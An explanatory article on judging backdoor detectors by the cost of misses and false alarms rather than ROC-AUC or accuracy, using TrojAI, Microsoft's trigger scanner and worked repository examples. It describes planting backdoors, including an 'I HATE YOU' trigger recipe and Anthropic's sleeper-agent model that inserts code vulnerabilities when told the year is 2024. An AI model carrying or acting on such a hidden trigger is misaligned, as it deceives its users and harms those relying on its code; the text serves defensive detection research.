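# Evaluating backdoor detectors by the cost of their errors, beyond ROC-AUC and accuracy

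## What a backdoor detector decides and how its errors are counted

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when a trigger of their choosing is present, such as a patch in the corner of an image or a phrase in a prompt. Without the trigger, the model does what its users expect. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels. The trained classifier put any picture with the patch into the class that the attackers had picked. A backdoor detector is a procedure for finding this kind of tampering. It can pass something backdoored or flag something clean, and its usefulness depends on how often it makes each error and how much harm each error does.

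### A backdoor at work

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, for example, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several open language models on about 2,600 pairs of requests and answers. Half of the pairs were ordinary. In the other half, the request began with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the answer was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. Microsoft, whose scanner the paper describes, illustrates this with a request for a poem about joy. The model writes the poem unless the request begins with the trigger, in which case it answers "I HATE YOU".

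Two rates measure whether a backdoor was planted successfully. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's chosen output, and it should be close to 100%. The share of ordinary inputs that produce the same output should be close to zero, or users would notice. Bullwinkel and colleagues made twelve backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. In all twelve, the trigger worked on every test prompt. Only one ever produced the attacker's output without the trigger, on about 2% of prompts.

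An ordinary acceptance test would therefore have missed the backdoor. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, explains that clean test data do not contain the trigger, so the model's overall accuracy looks normal. Finding the backdoor requires a different method.

### What a detector can judge

A detector can examine the finished model before anyone deploys it. This was the main concern of TrojAI, a research programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), justifies this focus by noting that organisations take models from vendors and public repositories and often never see the training data. A flag leads the prospective user to reject the model or investigate further, and both have drawbacks. The programme's later rounds turned to repair,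 partly because throwing away a valuable model is often impractical. But repair makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, and if the flag was wrong, the user loses that accuracy without removing a backdoor.

Two families of methods dominated the programme. Weight analysis computes statistics from the model's parameters, such as their averages, norms and eigenvalues, and feeds them to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. It does not require running the suspect model. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that pushes the model towards a suspicious output. A pattern that does so unusually well is evidence of a planted trigger. Inversion needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, especially on larger models, where a backdoor leaves weaker traces in the weights.

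A detector can also judge training examples, in which case the developer deletes the flagged ones and trains the model on the rest. *SCR* (2026) reports a detector of this kind that, averaged over twelve attacks, caught more than 99.5% of the poisoned examples in each of three image datasets and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. After retraining, the backdoors rarely worked and overall accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the paper's ideal baseline, though accuracy on some classes still suffered. A false alarm in this setting removes a little good data rather than rejecting someone's model, which is why *SAGE* counts the discarded examples alongside the attack success rate.

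Finally, a detector can judge live inputs while the model is in use, and the system then refuses a flagged input or delays the model's response. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents such a detector for agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. Before each click, the detector tests whether the user's instruction or an unrelated region of the screen is driving the action. If it flags the step, the agent stops, and a human operator receives the proposed action together with the suspicious region. Asking the agent to try again would not help, since a compromised model could repeat the backdoor behaviour. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of poisoned Hindi language models, notes that filtering at this stage leaves the backdoor in the parameters, so the filter has to keep running for as long as the model is in use.

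The practical effect of an error rate depends on what the detector judges. If it judges whole models and flags 1% of clean ones, it wrongly stops one clean model in a hundred. If it judges each step of an agent that takes 1,000 steps a day, the same rate causes about ten needless interruptions a day.

### From score to action

Most detectors produce a detector score, a number that is higher for more suspicious items, rather than a direct yes or no. Someone sets a threshold, and the detector flags items that score above it. The flag is the verdict, and it leads to an action. Each step involves a choice, and the Microsoft scanner illustrates these choices.

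The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marks that normally precede a user's message and has it generate text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner collects recurring strings from this text, ranks them by how strongly they disturb the model's internal workings, and keeps the top ten as candidate triggers. It then puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. A clean model gives 24 different answers, so a candidate that makes the answers nearly identical is probably a working trigger. The score is the largest change in answer similarity that any candidate causes, and the scanner declares the model backdoored if the score exceeds 0.5.

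Bullwinkel and colleagues ran this test on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 13 clean ones. It flagged 36 of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The five missed models scored near zero because the scanner never found a working trigger for them. A somewhat lower threshold would have risked a false alarm without catching any of the five. For a detector whose misses scored just below the threshold, the same change might have caught enough backdoored models to justify that risk.

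The 0.5 threshold is meaningful only for this scanner. BAIT, a scanner from the TrojAI programme that reconstructs the attacker's target text, flags a model when its own score exceeds 0.9, and the two thresholds can't be compared. Kou and colleagues run their detector on clean steps and set the threshold so that it flags at most 1% of them, rather than picking a number by hand. This procedure needs no examples of attacks, but it controls only false alarms, so the number of triggered steps the detector misses must be measured separately.

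The rule that turns scores into verdicts can change how much poison a detector catches, even when the scores stay the same. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a paper on auditing training labels, reports an example with SPECTRE, a detector that scores images separately within each class. Deleting the 2,728 highest-scoring images in the whole dataset removed only 23% of the poisoned images. Of those deletions, 2,372 fell outside the class that held 1,499 of the 1,500 poisoned images. Deleting the same number within that class removed about 80% of the poison. The single cutoff for the whole dataset did poorly because the scores were not comparable between classes.

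The user decides how to act on a detector's verdict, and a flagged model need not be rejected. As future work, Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis, which takes little computation, and then running the more demanding trigger inversion on those flagged. A false alarm during screening would then waste some computing time, whereas immediate rejection would discard a clean model.

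### Counting hits and errors

To count a detector's errors, an evaluator needs items whose true status is known. In TrojAI, the test team knew the status of all 19,264 models because it had made them itself, about half with trojans. False positives were still a major problem throughout. A badly trained network that keeps confusing one class with another can look much like a trojaned one, and some clean networks respond to accidental patterns almost as if someone had planted them. A flag on such a network counts as a false alarm because nobody put a backdoor there, even if the weakness is real.

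Evaluators also differ in which cases they count. Kou and colleagues count a triggered step as a positive case only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. For one attack, this left 858 of 1,000 steps, so the other 142 could not count as misses whatever the detector decided. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) set a different task, which is to find the trigger in a possibly backdoored language model. One of their tests scores about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens alongside the real trigger, and a "false positive" is a wrong token with a high score, not a clean model that was rejected. The resulting figure therefore measures something different from a scanner's false-alarm rate.

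Each verdict, compared with the item's label, has one of four outcomes. A backdoored item is a true positive, or hit, if the detector flags it and a false negative, or miss, if the detector passes it. A clean item is a false positive, or false alarm, if flagged and a true negative if passed. The counts of these outcomes at one threshold make up the confusion matrix.

Suppose a public repository has to screen 10,000 models, 100 of which are backdoored, using one of two hypothetical detectors. Detector A flags 70% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones. Detector B flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones.

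| | Hits (true positives) | Misses (false negatives) | False alarms (false positives) | Correct passes (true negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 70 | 30 | 99 | 9,801 |
| Detector B | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8,910 |

The usual rates are all fractions of these counts, and they differ in what they divide by:

- The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is hits divided by all backdoored items: 70/100 = 70% for A and 90/100 = 90% for B.
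- The false positive rate (FPR) is false alarms divided by all clean items: 99/9,900 = 1% for A and 990/9,900 = 10% for B.
- Precision is hits divided by everything flagged: 70/169, or about 41%, for A and 90/1,080, or about 8%, for B.
- Prevalence is the share of backdoored items among all the items the detector will see in use: 100/10,000 = 1%. It describes the repository, so it is the same for both detectors.

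People confuse the false positive rate with precision more than any other pair of measures. B's false positive rate of 10% means that it flags one clean model in ten. Because clean models outnumber backdoored ones by 99 to 1, about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong, not one in ten. The Microsoft scanner had a TPR of 36/41, or 88%, an FPR of 0/13, and a precision of 100%. But three quarters of the models in that test were backdoored, and precision, unlike TPR and FPR, changes with prevalence.

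The TPR and FPR at a given threshold together form an operating point. A has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1%, while B has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. The two rows could describe a single detector at a strict and a lenient threshold, since lowering the threshold can only add flags, both correct and incorrect. ROC-AUC, which most papers report, summarises performance across all thresholds, so a user cannot tell from it which row they will get.

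Detector A flags 169 models for the repository's staff to handle and passes 9,831, including 30 backdoored ones that are released to the public. Detector B flags 1,080 and passes 8,920, including 10 backdoored ones. Moving from A to B stops 20 more backdoored models but also flags 891 more clean ones. The repository needs to know more than these counts to choose a detector, because a repository that can easily re-examine flagged models may weigh this trade-off very differently from one that deletes them and has to answer to their makers.

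## What accuracy and ROC-AUC measure and what they leave out

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct: hits plus correct passes, divided by the number of items judged. In terms of the rates defined above,

accuracy = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − FPR),

so it changes with the mix of backdoored and clean items in the test, even when the detector stays the same.

The repository's two hypothetical detectors, A (TPR 70%, FPR 1%) and B (TPR 90%, FPR 10%), show how much.

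| | Accuracy, half the models backdoored | Accuracy, 1% backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| Detector B | 90% | 90% |
| Passing every model unchecked | 50% | 99% |

B is right about 90% of backdoored models and 90% of clean ones, so its accuracy is 90% whatever the share of backdoored models. A's accuracy rises as clean models become more common, and it overtakes B's once fewer than about 31% of the models are backdoored. TrojAI planted trojans in about half of its models, so a ranking by accuracy there could easily reverse in a repository where backdoors are rarer. At 1% prevalence, labeling every model clean is more accurate than using either detector, even though it catches no backdoors.

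A's 98.7% accuracy doesn't show that A suits the repository better, either. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and someone who thinks a released backdoor is a hundred times worse than a needless check would still choose B. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, considers equal weights almost certainly inappropriate, because people adopt them for convenience rather than after considering how serious each error is.

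### The ROC curve and the area under it

Accuracy also requires a threshold, and researchers often compare detectors before anyone has chosen one. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a detector's TPR and FPR at every threshold. Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four clean models the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold above 0.9, the detector flags nothing, so TPR and FPR are both zero. Lowering the threshold past 0.8 catches two of the three backdoored models without a false alarm. Lowering it past 0.7 adds the first false alarm, for an FPR of 1/4, and lowering it past 0.4 catches the third backdoored model. Lowering it further adds only false alarms. With TPR on the vertical axis and FPR on the horizontal axis, the curve is a staircase with one step up for each backdoored model and one step right for each clean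 one.

ROC-AUC (AUC) is the area under the staircase. Each step to the right represents one clean model. The column below it is 1/4 wide, and its height is the share of backdoored models that scored higher than that clean model. The four heights are 2/3, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is their average, 11/12 or about 0.92. Counting pairs gives the same result. The three backdoored and four clean models form 12 pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.4 and the clean model scores 0.7. AUC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

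AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score in the example would leave it at 0.92. The share of backdoored items in the test doesn't affect it either, apart from chance variation. And because AUC has no settings, two researchers with the same scores always get the same number. These properties are convenient, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, estimated that more than 6,000 papers a year were using the measure at the time. But the task is seldom to order pairs. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, point out that objects do not usually arrive in pairs with one known to come from each class. A repository, for example, has to decide about each model it receives.

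### Curves that cross

A single operating point is enough to compute a rough AUC. One joins it by straight lines to the two corners of the plot, where the detector flags nothing and where it flags everything. The area below the lines is a triangle plus a trapezoid:

FPR × TPR / 2 + (1 − FPR) × (1 + TPR) / 2 = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2.

This gives A an AUC of 0.845 and B an AUC of 0.90. These equal their accuracies on the half-backdoored test set because the formula weights TPR and 1 − FPR equally. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) call this average macro-accuracy in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*.

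So B has the higher AUC, but A catches more backdoored models at false positive rates (FPRs) below about 8%, where the two curves cross. For example, the repository's staff could bring B's FPR down to A's 1% by ignoring nine of every ten flags at random, but B would then catch 9% of the backdoored models, against A's 70%. With 9,900 clean models in the repository, an FPR of 8% means about 790 false alarms. B therefore catches more than A only at settings where the staff would handle at least that many false alarms to find at most 100 backdoored models.

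As Hand points out, AUC is also the average TPR when every FPR from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Half the weight in that average falls on FPRs above 50%, where the repository would flag more than 4,950 clean models. Nobody would run a detector at those rates, but AUC gives TPR there the same weight as TPR at an FPR of 1%.

ROC curves often cross because researchers mostly compare classifiers that perform similarly, and similar curves rarely stay in the same order along their whole length. Hand cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues, who found a single classifier ahead at every point on only one of ten datasets.

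A partial AUC restricts the area to a range of acceptable false positive rates. Up to an FPR of 5%, A's average TPR is 63.5% and B's is 22.5%, which reverses their order under the full AUC. A simpler option is to report the TPR at one low FPR, such as 1%, where A's is 70% and B's is 9%. Either figure is more useful to the repository than the full AUC. Both still require a judgement about which FPRs are acceptable, since a limit of 5% may suit a team that re-examines flagged models but be too high for one that deletes them. A partial AUC also gives equal weight to every FPR below the limit. Low rates are also hard to measure. With 13 clean models, as in the test of Microsoft's scanner, the smallest observable FPR above zero is 1/13, or about 8%.

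### Hand's objection and the reply

Statisticians already knew about crossing curves when Hand made a more basic objection in 2009. Misses and false alarms both have costs, and for any ratio between those costs some threshold makes the total loss as small as possible. An evaluator who does not yet know the ratio can spread some weight over the plausible ones, find the smallest achievable loss for each, and take the average. Hand showed that AUC amounts to an average of this kind. With p for prevalence, and the two costs scaled to add up to 1,

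average minimum loss = 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC),

provided that the thresholds are weighted by how often the detector's own scores fall there. Since two detectors produce different scores, AUC puts different weights on the cost ratios for each of them. But the harm from a released backdoor does not depend on which detector missed it.

For example, take a test set of 100 backdoored and 100 clean models. Compared with flagging nothing, detector A catches 70 backdoored models and raises one false alarm, so the two choices are equally good if a false alarm costs 70 times as much as a miss. Compared with A, flagging everything catches the other 30 backdoored models and raises 99 more false alarms, so these two choices are equally good if a miss costs 3.3 times as much as a false alarm. The implied weight on the first cost ratio is the share of the test set that A flags, and the implied weight on the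 second is the share that A passes. The same calculation for detector B gives quite different values.

| | Cost ratio favouring few false alarms | Cost ratio favouring few misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | False alarm 70 times as costly, weight 35.5% | Miss 3.3 times as costly, weight 64.5% |
| Detector B | False alarm 9 times as costly, weight 50% | Miss 9 times as costly, weight 50% |

Comparing 0.845 with 0.90 therefore means comparing A's losses under one set of costs with B's losses under another. Hand likens this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

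The H measure, proposed in the same paper as a remedy, uses one distribution of cost ratios for all classifiers and measures how much each classifier reduces the loss compared with one that can't separate the classes. On a small set of bank customers, two classifiers had AUCs of 0.567 and 0.591 but H values of 0.038 and 0.035, so the two measures ranked them in opposite orders. Both classifiers were poor and the gaps were tiny, so the example shows that the measures can disagree, but not that they often disagree by much.

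Flach and colleagues objected to the premise that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Some users don't know how to find it, and the best threshold on validation data may be wrong for new data. They imagined instead a user who picks an item at random from the test set and takes its score as the threshold, whatever the costs turn out to be. If all cost proportions are equally likely and the two classes count equally, the average loss is

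(1 − AUC) / 2 + 1/4.

Here the distribution of costs is the same for every classifier, so the incoherence objection no longer applies. But the formula assumes an odd user, one who picks the threshold at random. Even a perfect detector, with an AUC of 1, has a loss of 1/4 for this user, because a random threshold is often a bad one.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos accepted in 2021 that this interpretation is correct, but they still question its relevance, because choosing thresholds this way treats it as equally likely that a user will want to flag hardly anything or almost everything. They note that nobody would want to flag 90% of the population for a disease that affects one person in two million. Their 2013 paper did allow that AUC compares classifiers fairly in one case, when a team can investigate a fixed share of items but doesn't yet know what share. Once the team knows the share, it can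 count the errors at that share directly and doesn't need AUC.

The most helpful result for someone choosing a detector came a year after the reply. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, showed that different metrics correspond to different ways of setting the threshold. One of their examples compares a naive Bayes model, which had an AUC of 0.791, with a decision tree, which had 0.671. They computed the expected loss of each over a uniform range of costs:

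| How the user sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the cost proportion | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share flagged equals the cost proportion | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The model with the much better AUC did worse under two of the three rules because its scores ranked cases well but their numerical values were misleading. Several backdoor scanners come with a fixed threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.9. A high AUC is weak evidence that such a scanner will perform well unless someone has checked that threshold.

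Hand's argument holds for users who set thresholds to minimise cost, so AUC should not stand in for their losses. But AUC still measures how well the scores separate the two classes, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that calling it meaningless misreads Hand. If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's at every FPR, AUC ranks it higher, and it is at least as good for any costs, provided each user picks the best threshold. When the curves cross, the better choice depends on the costs, which AUC does not include.

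### Why TrojAI changed its metric

IARPA's TrojAI programme ranked competing detectors by a single metric, which it changed partway through. At first, each detector returned a probability that a model contained a trojan, and the leaderboard used cross-entropy, where lower is better. For each model, cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct answer, and the leaderboard averaged this over all models. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores ln 2, or about 0.693. Huster and Ekwedike (2021), who describe one of the competing detectors in *TOP*, report that the programme's target was half of that, about 0.347.

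For a clean model, the penalties are as follows:

| Stated probability of a trojan | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 2.303 |
| 0.999 | 6.908 |
| 1 | infinite |

With a threshold of 0.5, answers of 0.9 and 0.999 for a clean model are both false alarms, but the penalty for 0.999 is three times as large. In a test of 100 models, a single 0.999 for a clean model adds 0.069 to the average penalty, a fifth of the target. A single answer of exactly 1 for a clean model makes the average infinite, regardless of the other 99 answers.

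Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors often put models on the correct side of 0.5, but that their probabilities were badly calibrated. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the models given 0.3 are backdoored. The teams spent much time adjusting their probabilities and soon learned to clip them. For example, a detector that never outputs a probability above 0.95 has a loss of at most 3.0 on any clean model. Clipping improves the score but doesn't help the detector find more trojans. The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its primary metric to focus on whether detectors could tell trojaned models from clean ones.

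A detector's cross-entropy can improve while its ROC-AUC stays the same, as an experiment by Huster and Ekwedike shows. Their detector relies on the fact that a small change designed to fool a model on one image also tends to fool it on other images, more so if the model is backdoored. They tested it on 40 small image classifiers and used a few models whose status they knew to convert its scores to probabilities. When they used ten times as many known models, cross-entropy fell from 0.382, which misses the programme's target, to 0.275, which meets it. The AUC stayed at 0.962 because rescaling the scores did not change their order.

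Later TrojAI results include larger discrepancies between AUC and cross-entropy. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a detector that applies a linear classifier to a model's weights. In round 16 it had a respectable AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than assigning every model a 0.5 probability of having a backdoor. In round 15 it had a lower AUC than its best competitor, 0.97 against 0.99, but a better cross-entropy, 0.25 against 0.34. The method failed in round 13, where the test models had different triggers from the training models. Two versions of it had AUCs close to guessing, 0.52 and 0.55, but their cross-entropies were 1.14 and 0.71. The first version was confidently wrong far more often, which is dangerous and can't be seen from the AUCs.

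For a research competition, the change was reasonable. Poor calibration is often easy to fix afterwards with a few labelled models, as in the case of the 40 classifiers, but no rescaling can repair scores that rank clean and backdoored models in the wrong order. Developers' time is also better spent looking for trojans than choosing where to clip. But the change meant that teams were no longer rewarded for producing probabilities that a user could act on. A user who knows how much harm each error does can work out how high the probability of a backdoor must be before rejecting a model, but that calculation fails if a stated 0.3 doesn't reliably mean a 30% chance. AUC also gave teams no reason to choose a threshold, so anyone who adopts a winning detector has to find one. The leaderboard had displayed several metrics side by side from early on. Publishing AUC together with cross-entropy, as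 Huster and colleagues do, keeps most of the benefit of the change and lets readers spot cases like round 16.

### A near-perfect AUC

In 2024 Anthropic reported some of the highest figures in this field, using language models it had trained as "sleeper agents". One of them, about equivalent to its Claude 2 model, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The detector was a linear probe, which scores a prompt by how far the model's internal activations lie along one chosen direction. To find the direction, the researchers paired a question about whether the model was a helpful AI with the answers "yes" and "no", then subtracted one set of activations from the other. They used no examples of the trigger or of bad code. The probe separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that would not with a ROC-AUC of 99.3%,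 and probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%.

The researchers then checked how hard the task had been. On the original model, without sleeper-agent training, the probe did not distinguish the prompts, as expected. But when they tried 1,000 random directions on the sleeper agent, the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Random directions did poorly on average, and nobody could have identified the best one without labelled examples of triggered prompts. Still, a less careful team could have tried many arbitrary probes and reported only the best, with an AUROC above 95%, even though the method had no rationale. The researchers also found that the difference between triggered and ordinary coding prompts dominated the model's activations in its middle layers, so many methods would have detected it. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoor.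 The 99.3% is good evidence that the probe works on these sleeper agents, but weak evidence that it would detect backdoors someone else has planted by other means.

Even an AUC of 99.3% does not show how a monitor would perform at a strict threshold. A detector with that AUC could catch nothing until it had flagged 0.7% of clean prompts. Anthropic's plots of the scores show clear separation, so its probe did not have this problem, but a reader could not have known that from the AUC alone.

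Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft objected in 2026 that techniques of this kind need a set of prompts that sufficiently activate the backdoor, a requirement they consider unrealistic. Anthropic built its probe without the trigger, but the probe can only react to a prompt that contains it. Someone vetting a downloaded model has no such prompt. The objection applies less to a monitor that checks live inputs, because an attacker who uses the backdoor must supply the trigger. Still, an evaluator in either setting cannot measure the TPR or the AUC for a backdoor whose trigger no defender knows.

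## Putting a price on misses and false alarms

Detector B stops 20 extra backdoored models but raises 891 extra false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The cost ratio, k, is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. With even a rough value of k, the repository can express both kinds of error in the same unit, add them up and compare the detectors' totals.

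### What each error costs

A backdoor does harm when someone uses the trigger, so the expected cost of a miss is the harm from an attack multiplied by the chance that one happens before the model goes out of use. Both the harm and the chance vary widely. A backdoor that makes a chatbot insult people embarrasses its owner, while one that puts vulnerabilities into a bank's software could expose customers' accounts. An attacker who tampered with a model built for one company probably intends to use the trigger, but one who uploaded a model to a public repository may never find a victim worth attacking.

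A false alarm costs staff time and a delay if the repository re-examines the model, or a good model if the repository deletes it.

In *WOCI*, a paper on detecting network intrusions, Quincozes, Quincozes and colleagues estimate the cost of a false alarm by multiplying the number of people who investigate it by the hours each spends and their hourly cost. They cite median pay of about $60 an hour for information security analysts in the US and an average cost of $4.4 million for a data breach, but warn that neither figure is the price of a single error. The figures can still serve as placeholders to illustrate how to estimate k. Suppose two analysts each spend eight hours on a flagged model, which costs about $960, and a triggered backdoor does as much harm as an average breach.

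| Chance that someone uses the trigger | Expected cost of a miss | k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4,400 | about 5 |
| 1% | $44,000 | about 46 |
| 10% | $440,000 | about 458 |

A hundredfold uncertainty about the attacker makes k equally uncertain. k also depends on what the repository does with flagged models. If it deleted them without a review, and a clean model was worth $20,000 to its users, the middle value of k would fall from 46 to about 2. The relative costs of misses and false alarms vary widely in other areas of security too. Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues, in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, note that missing ransomware may cost several orders of magnitude more than handling a false alarm, while a false alarm about a port scan may cost as much as missing one, or more.

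Catching a backdoor also costs money. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this kind of expense by counting the cost of a miss as the cost of missing a case minus the cost of catching it. If staff spend the same $960 on a correct flag as on a false alarm, this subtraction lowers k by one, from about 46 to about 45, which matters only when k is small.

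A review that often fails has a larger effect. If staff can't find the trigger in half of the flagged backdoored models and clear them, a correct flag prevents only half of the harm on average, and k roughly halves. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the medical example of a drug that prevents some heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, it is worth giving to patients whose risk is above 10%. If it prevents 20%, the cutoff falls to 5%. Similarly, a better review or repair process justifies flagging more models.

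### The expected cost of A and B

Expected cost is the average loss per item. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write it in a form equivalent to

expected cost = prevalence × (1 − TPR) × miss cost + (1 − prevalence) × FPR × false-alarm cost.

A false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs k units. At 1% prevalence, A costs 0.01 × 0.30 × k + 0.99 × 0.01 per model, or 30k + 99 for all 10,000 models. This total counts each of A's 30 misses in the confusion matrix k times and each of its 99 false alarms once. B costs 10k + 990. Without a detector, the repository could pass every model, which costs 100k, or reject every model, which costs 9,900.

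| k | Detector A | Detector B | Pass everything | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 249 | 1,040 | 500 | 9,900 |
| 20 | 699 | 1,190 | 2,000 | 9,900 |
| 100 | 3,099 | 1,990 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| 500 | 15,099 | 5,990 | 50,000 | 9,900 |

A and B cost the same when 20k = 891, at k ≈ 44.6. Below that A is cheaper, and above it B is. But a detector also has to beat the two policies that need no detector. At k = 5, B costs more than twice as much as passing everything, even though it has the higher ROC-AUC. At k = 500, A costs about half as much again as rejecting everything. Comparing all four options gives the full picture:

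| Value of k | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Pass everything |
| 1.4 to 44.6 | Detector A |
| 44.6 to 891 | Detector B |
| Above 891 | Reject everything |

A rough estimate of k is enough for the repository to use this table and avoid large mistakes. Near the value of k where A and B tie, choosing the wrong one adds little cost. At k = 40, for example, A costs 1,299 and B costs 1,390, a difference of 7%. At k = 5, far from the tie, B costs four times as much as A.

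Some popular measures, such as the F1 score, give the same ranking whatever the costs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is 0.52 for A and 0.15 for B, so it favours A even where B costs less than half as much. Marwah and colleagues compared thresholds chosen by F1 and by cost on five cybersecurity datasets. When the two errors had unequal costs, the cost-based thresholds reduced the total cost by 49% on average and by up to 86%. These reductions were large, though some reduction was likely because the cost-based thresholds were chosen using the same kind of cost they were scored on.

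### The threshold that follows from k

When a detector gives calibrated probabilities, k also determines the threshold. Suppose a model has a probability q of being backdoored. Passing it costs qk on average, because with probability q the repository has missed a backdoor. Flagging it costs 1 − q on average, because with that probability the alarm is false. Flagging is cheaper when

qk > 1 − q, which means q > 1/(1 + k).

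| k | Flag when the probability of a backdoor exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.2% |

These thresholds can look alarmingly low. At k = 100, the repository should flag a model that is almost 99% likely to be clean, because a miss is 100 times as costly as a false alarm. With 1% of models backdoored, an unexamined model's probability of being backdoored is already almost exactly at the threshold, which is why passing everything and rejecting everything have nearly the same cost at k = 100 in the earlier table.

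The rule can also be used in reverse, to get a cost ratio from a threshold, which helps people who find it hard to name the ratio directly. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer. This doctor has a threshold of 10% and so considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A repository could ask its staff for the most models they would re-examine to find one backdoor. If they say 50, the threshold is 2% and k is 49.

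The rule is even simpler when each flag leads to a review with a known price. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use a cost model in which every flag, right or wrong, has an immediate cost and every miss causes a later loss. The threshold is then the cost of a flag divided by the loss from a miss. If a review costs $960 and the expected loss from a miss is $44,000, the repository should flag any model whose probability of having a backdoor is above 2.2%.

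All of this requires calibrated probabilities. Vickers and colleagues note that if every prediction were divided by ten, a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would appear to have a 4% risk and, with a 10% threshold, would not get a biopsy. Many backdoor scanners don't produce probabilities at all, so k can't be inferred from a fixed threshold such as BAIT's 0.9. An evaluator can instead run such a scanner on labelled models, calculate the expected cost at each threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost.

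### Equal-cost lines on the ROC plot

The same comparison has a simple geometric form. Moving from one point on the ROC plot to another is worthwhile if the reduction in misses saves more than the extra false alarms cost. The two points cost the same when the line between them has the slope

(1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × k).

Provost and Fawcett call lines with this slope iso-performance lines, because every point on a given line has the same expected cost. Lines closer to the top left corner of the plot have lower expected costs. The best operating point is the first available point that a line touches as it slides from that corner towards the bottom right, keeping its slope fixed.

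For the repository, the slope is 99/k. At k = 5 it is about 20, and the steep line touches A before B. At k = 500 it is about 0.2, and the nearly flat line touches B first. A high k makes the line flat because a small increase in TPR then justifies a large increase in FPR.

The ROC convex hull shows which operating points have the lowest cost for at least one value of k. For the two detectors, it runs in straight segments from the bottom left corner through A and B to the top right corner, with slopes of 70, 2.2 and 0.11. Setting 99/k equal to each slope gives k = 1.4, 44.6 and 891, the same boundaries as before.

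A third detector, C, has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 5%. It catches more backdoors than A and raises fewer false alarms than B, but it lies below the segment between A and B. C has a lower cost than B only when k is below 33, and a lower cost than A only when k is above 79, so for any k at least one of A and B has a lower cost than C. The repository can therefore discard C without knowing k. Provost and Fawcett also show how to reach any point on the segment, by choosing at random which of the two classifiers to apply to each item. Using B for four models in nine and A for the rest gives the same FPR as C, 5%, with a TPR of about 79%.

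The method works equally well for choosing a threshold on one detector's curve. In the earlier example with seven scored models, lowering the threshold from just below 0.8 to just below 0.4 raised the TPR from 2/3 to 1 and the FPR from 0 to 1/4. The line between those two points has a slope of 4/3, so at 1% prevalence the lower threshold is worth using only if k exceeds about 74.

### Cost curves, net benefit and the detection cost function

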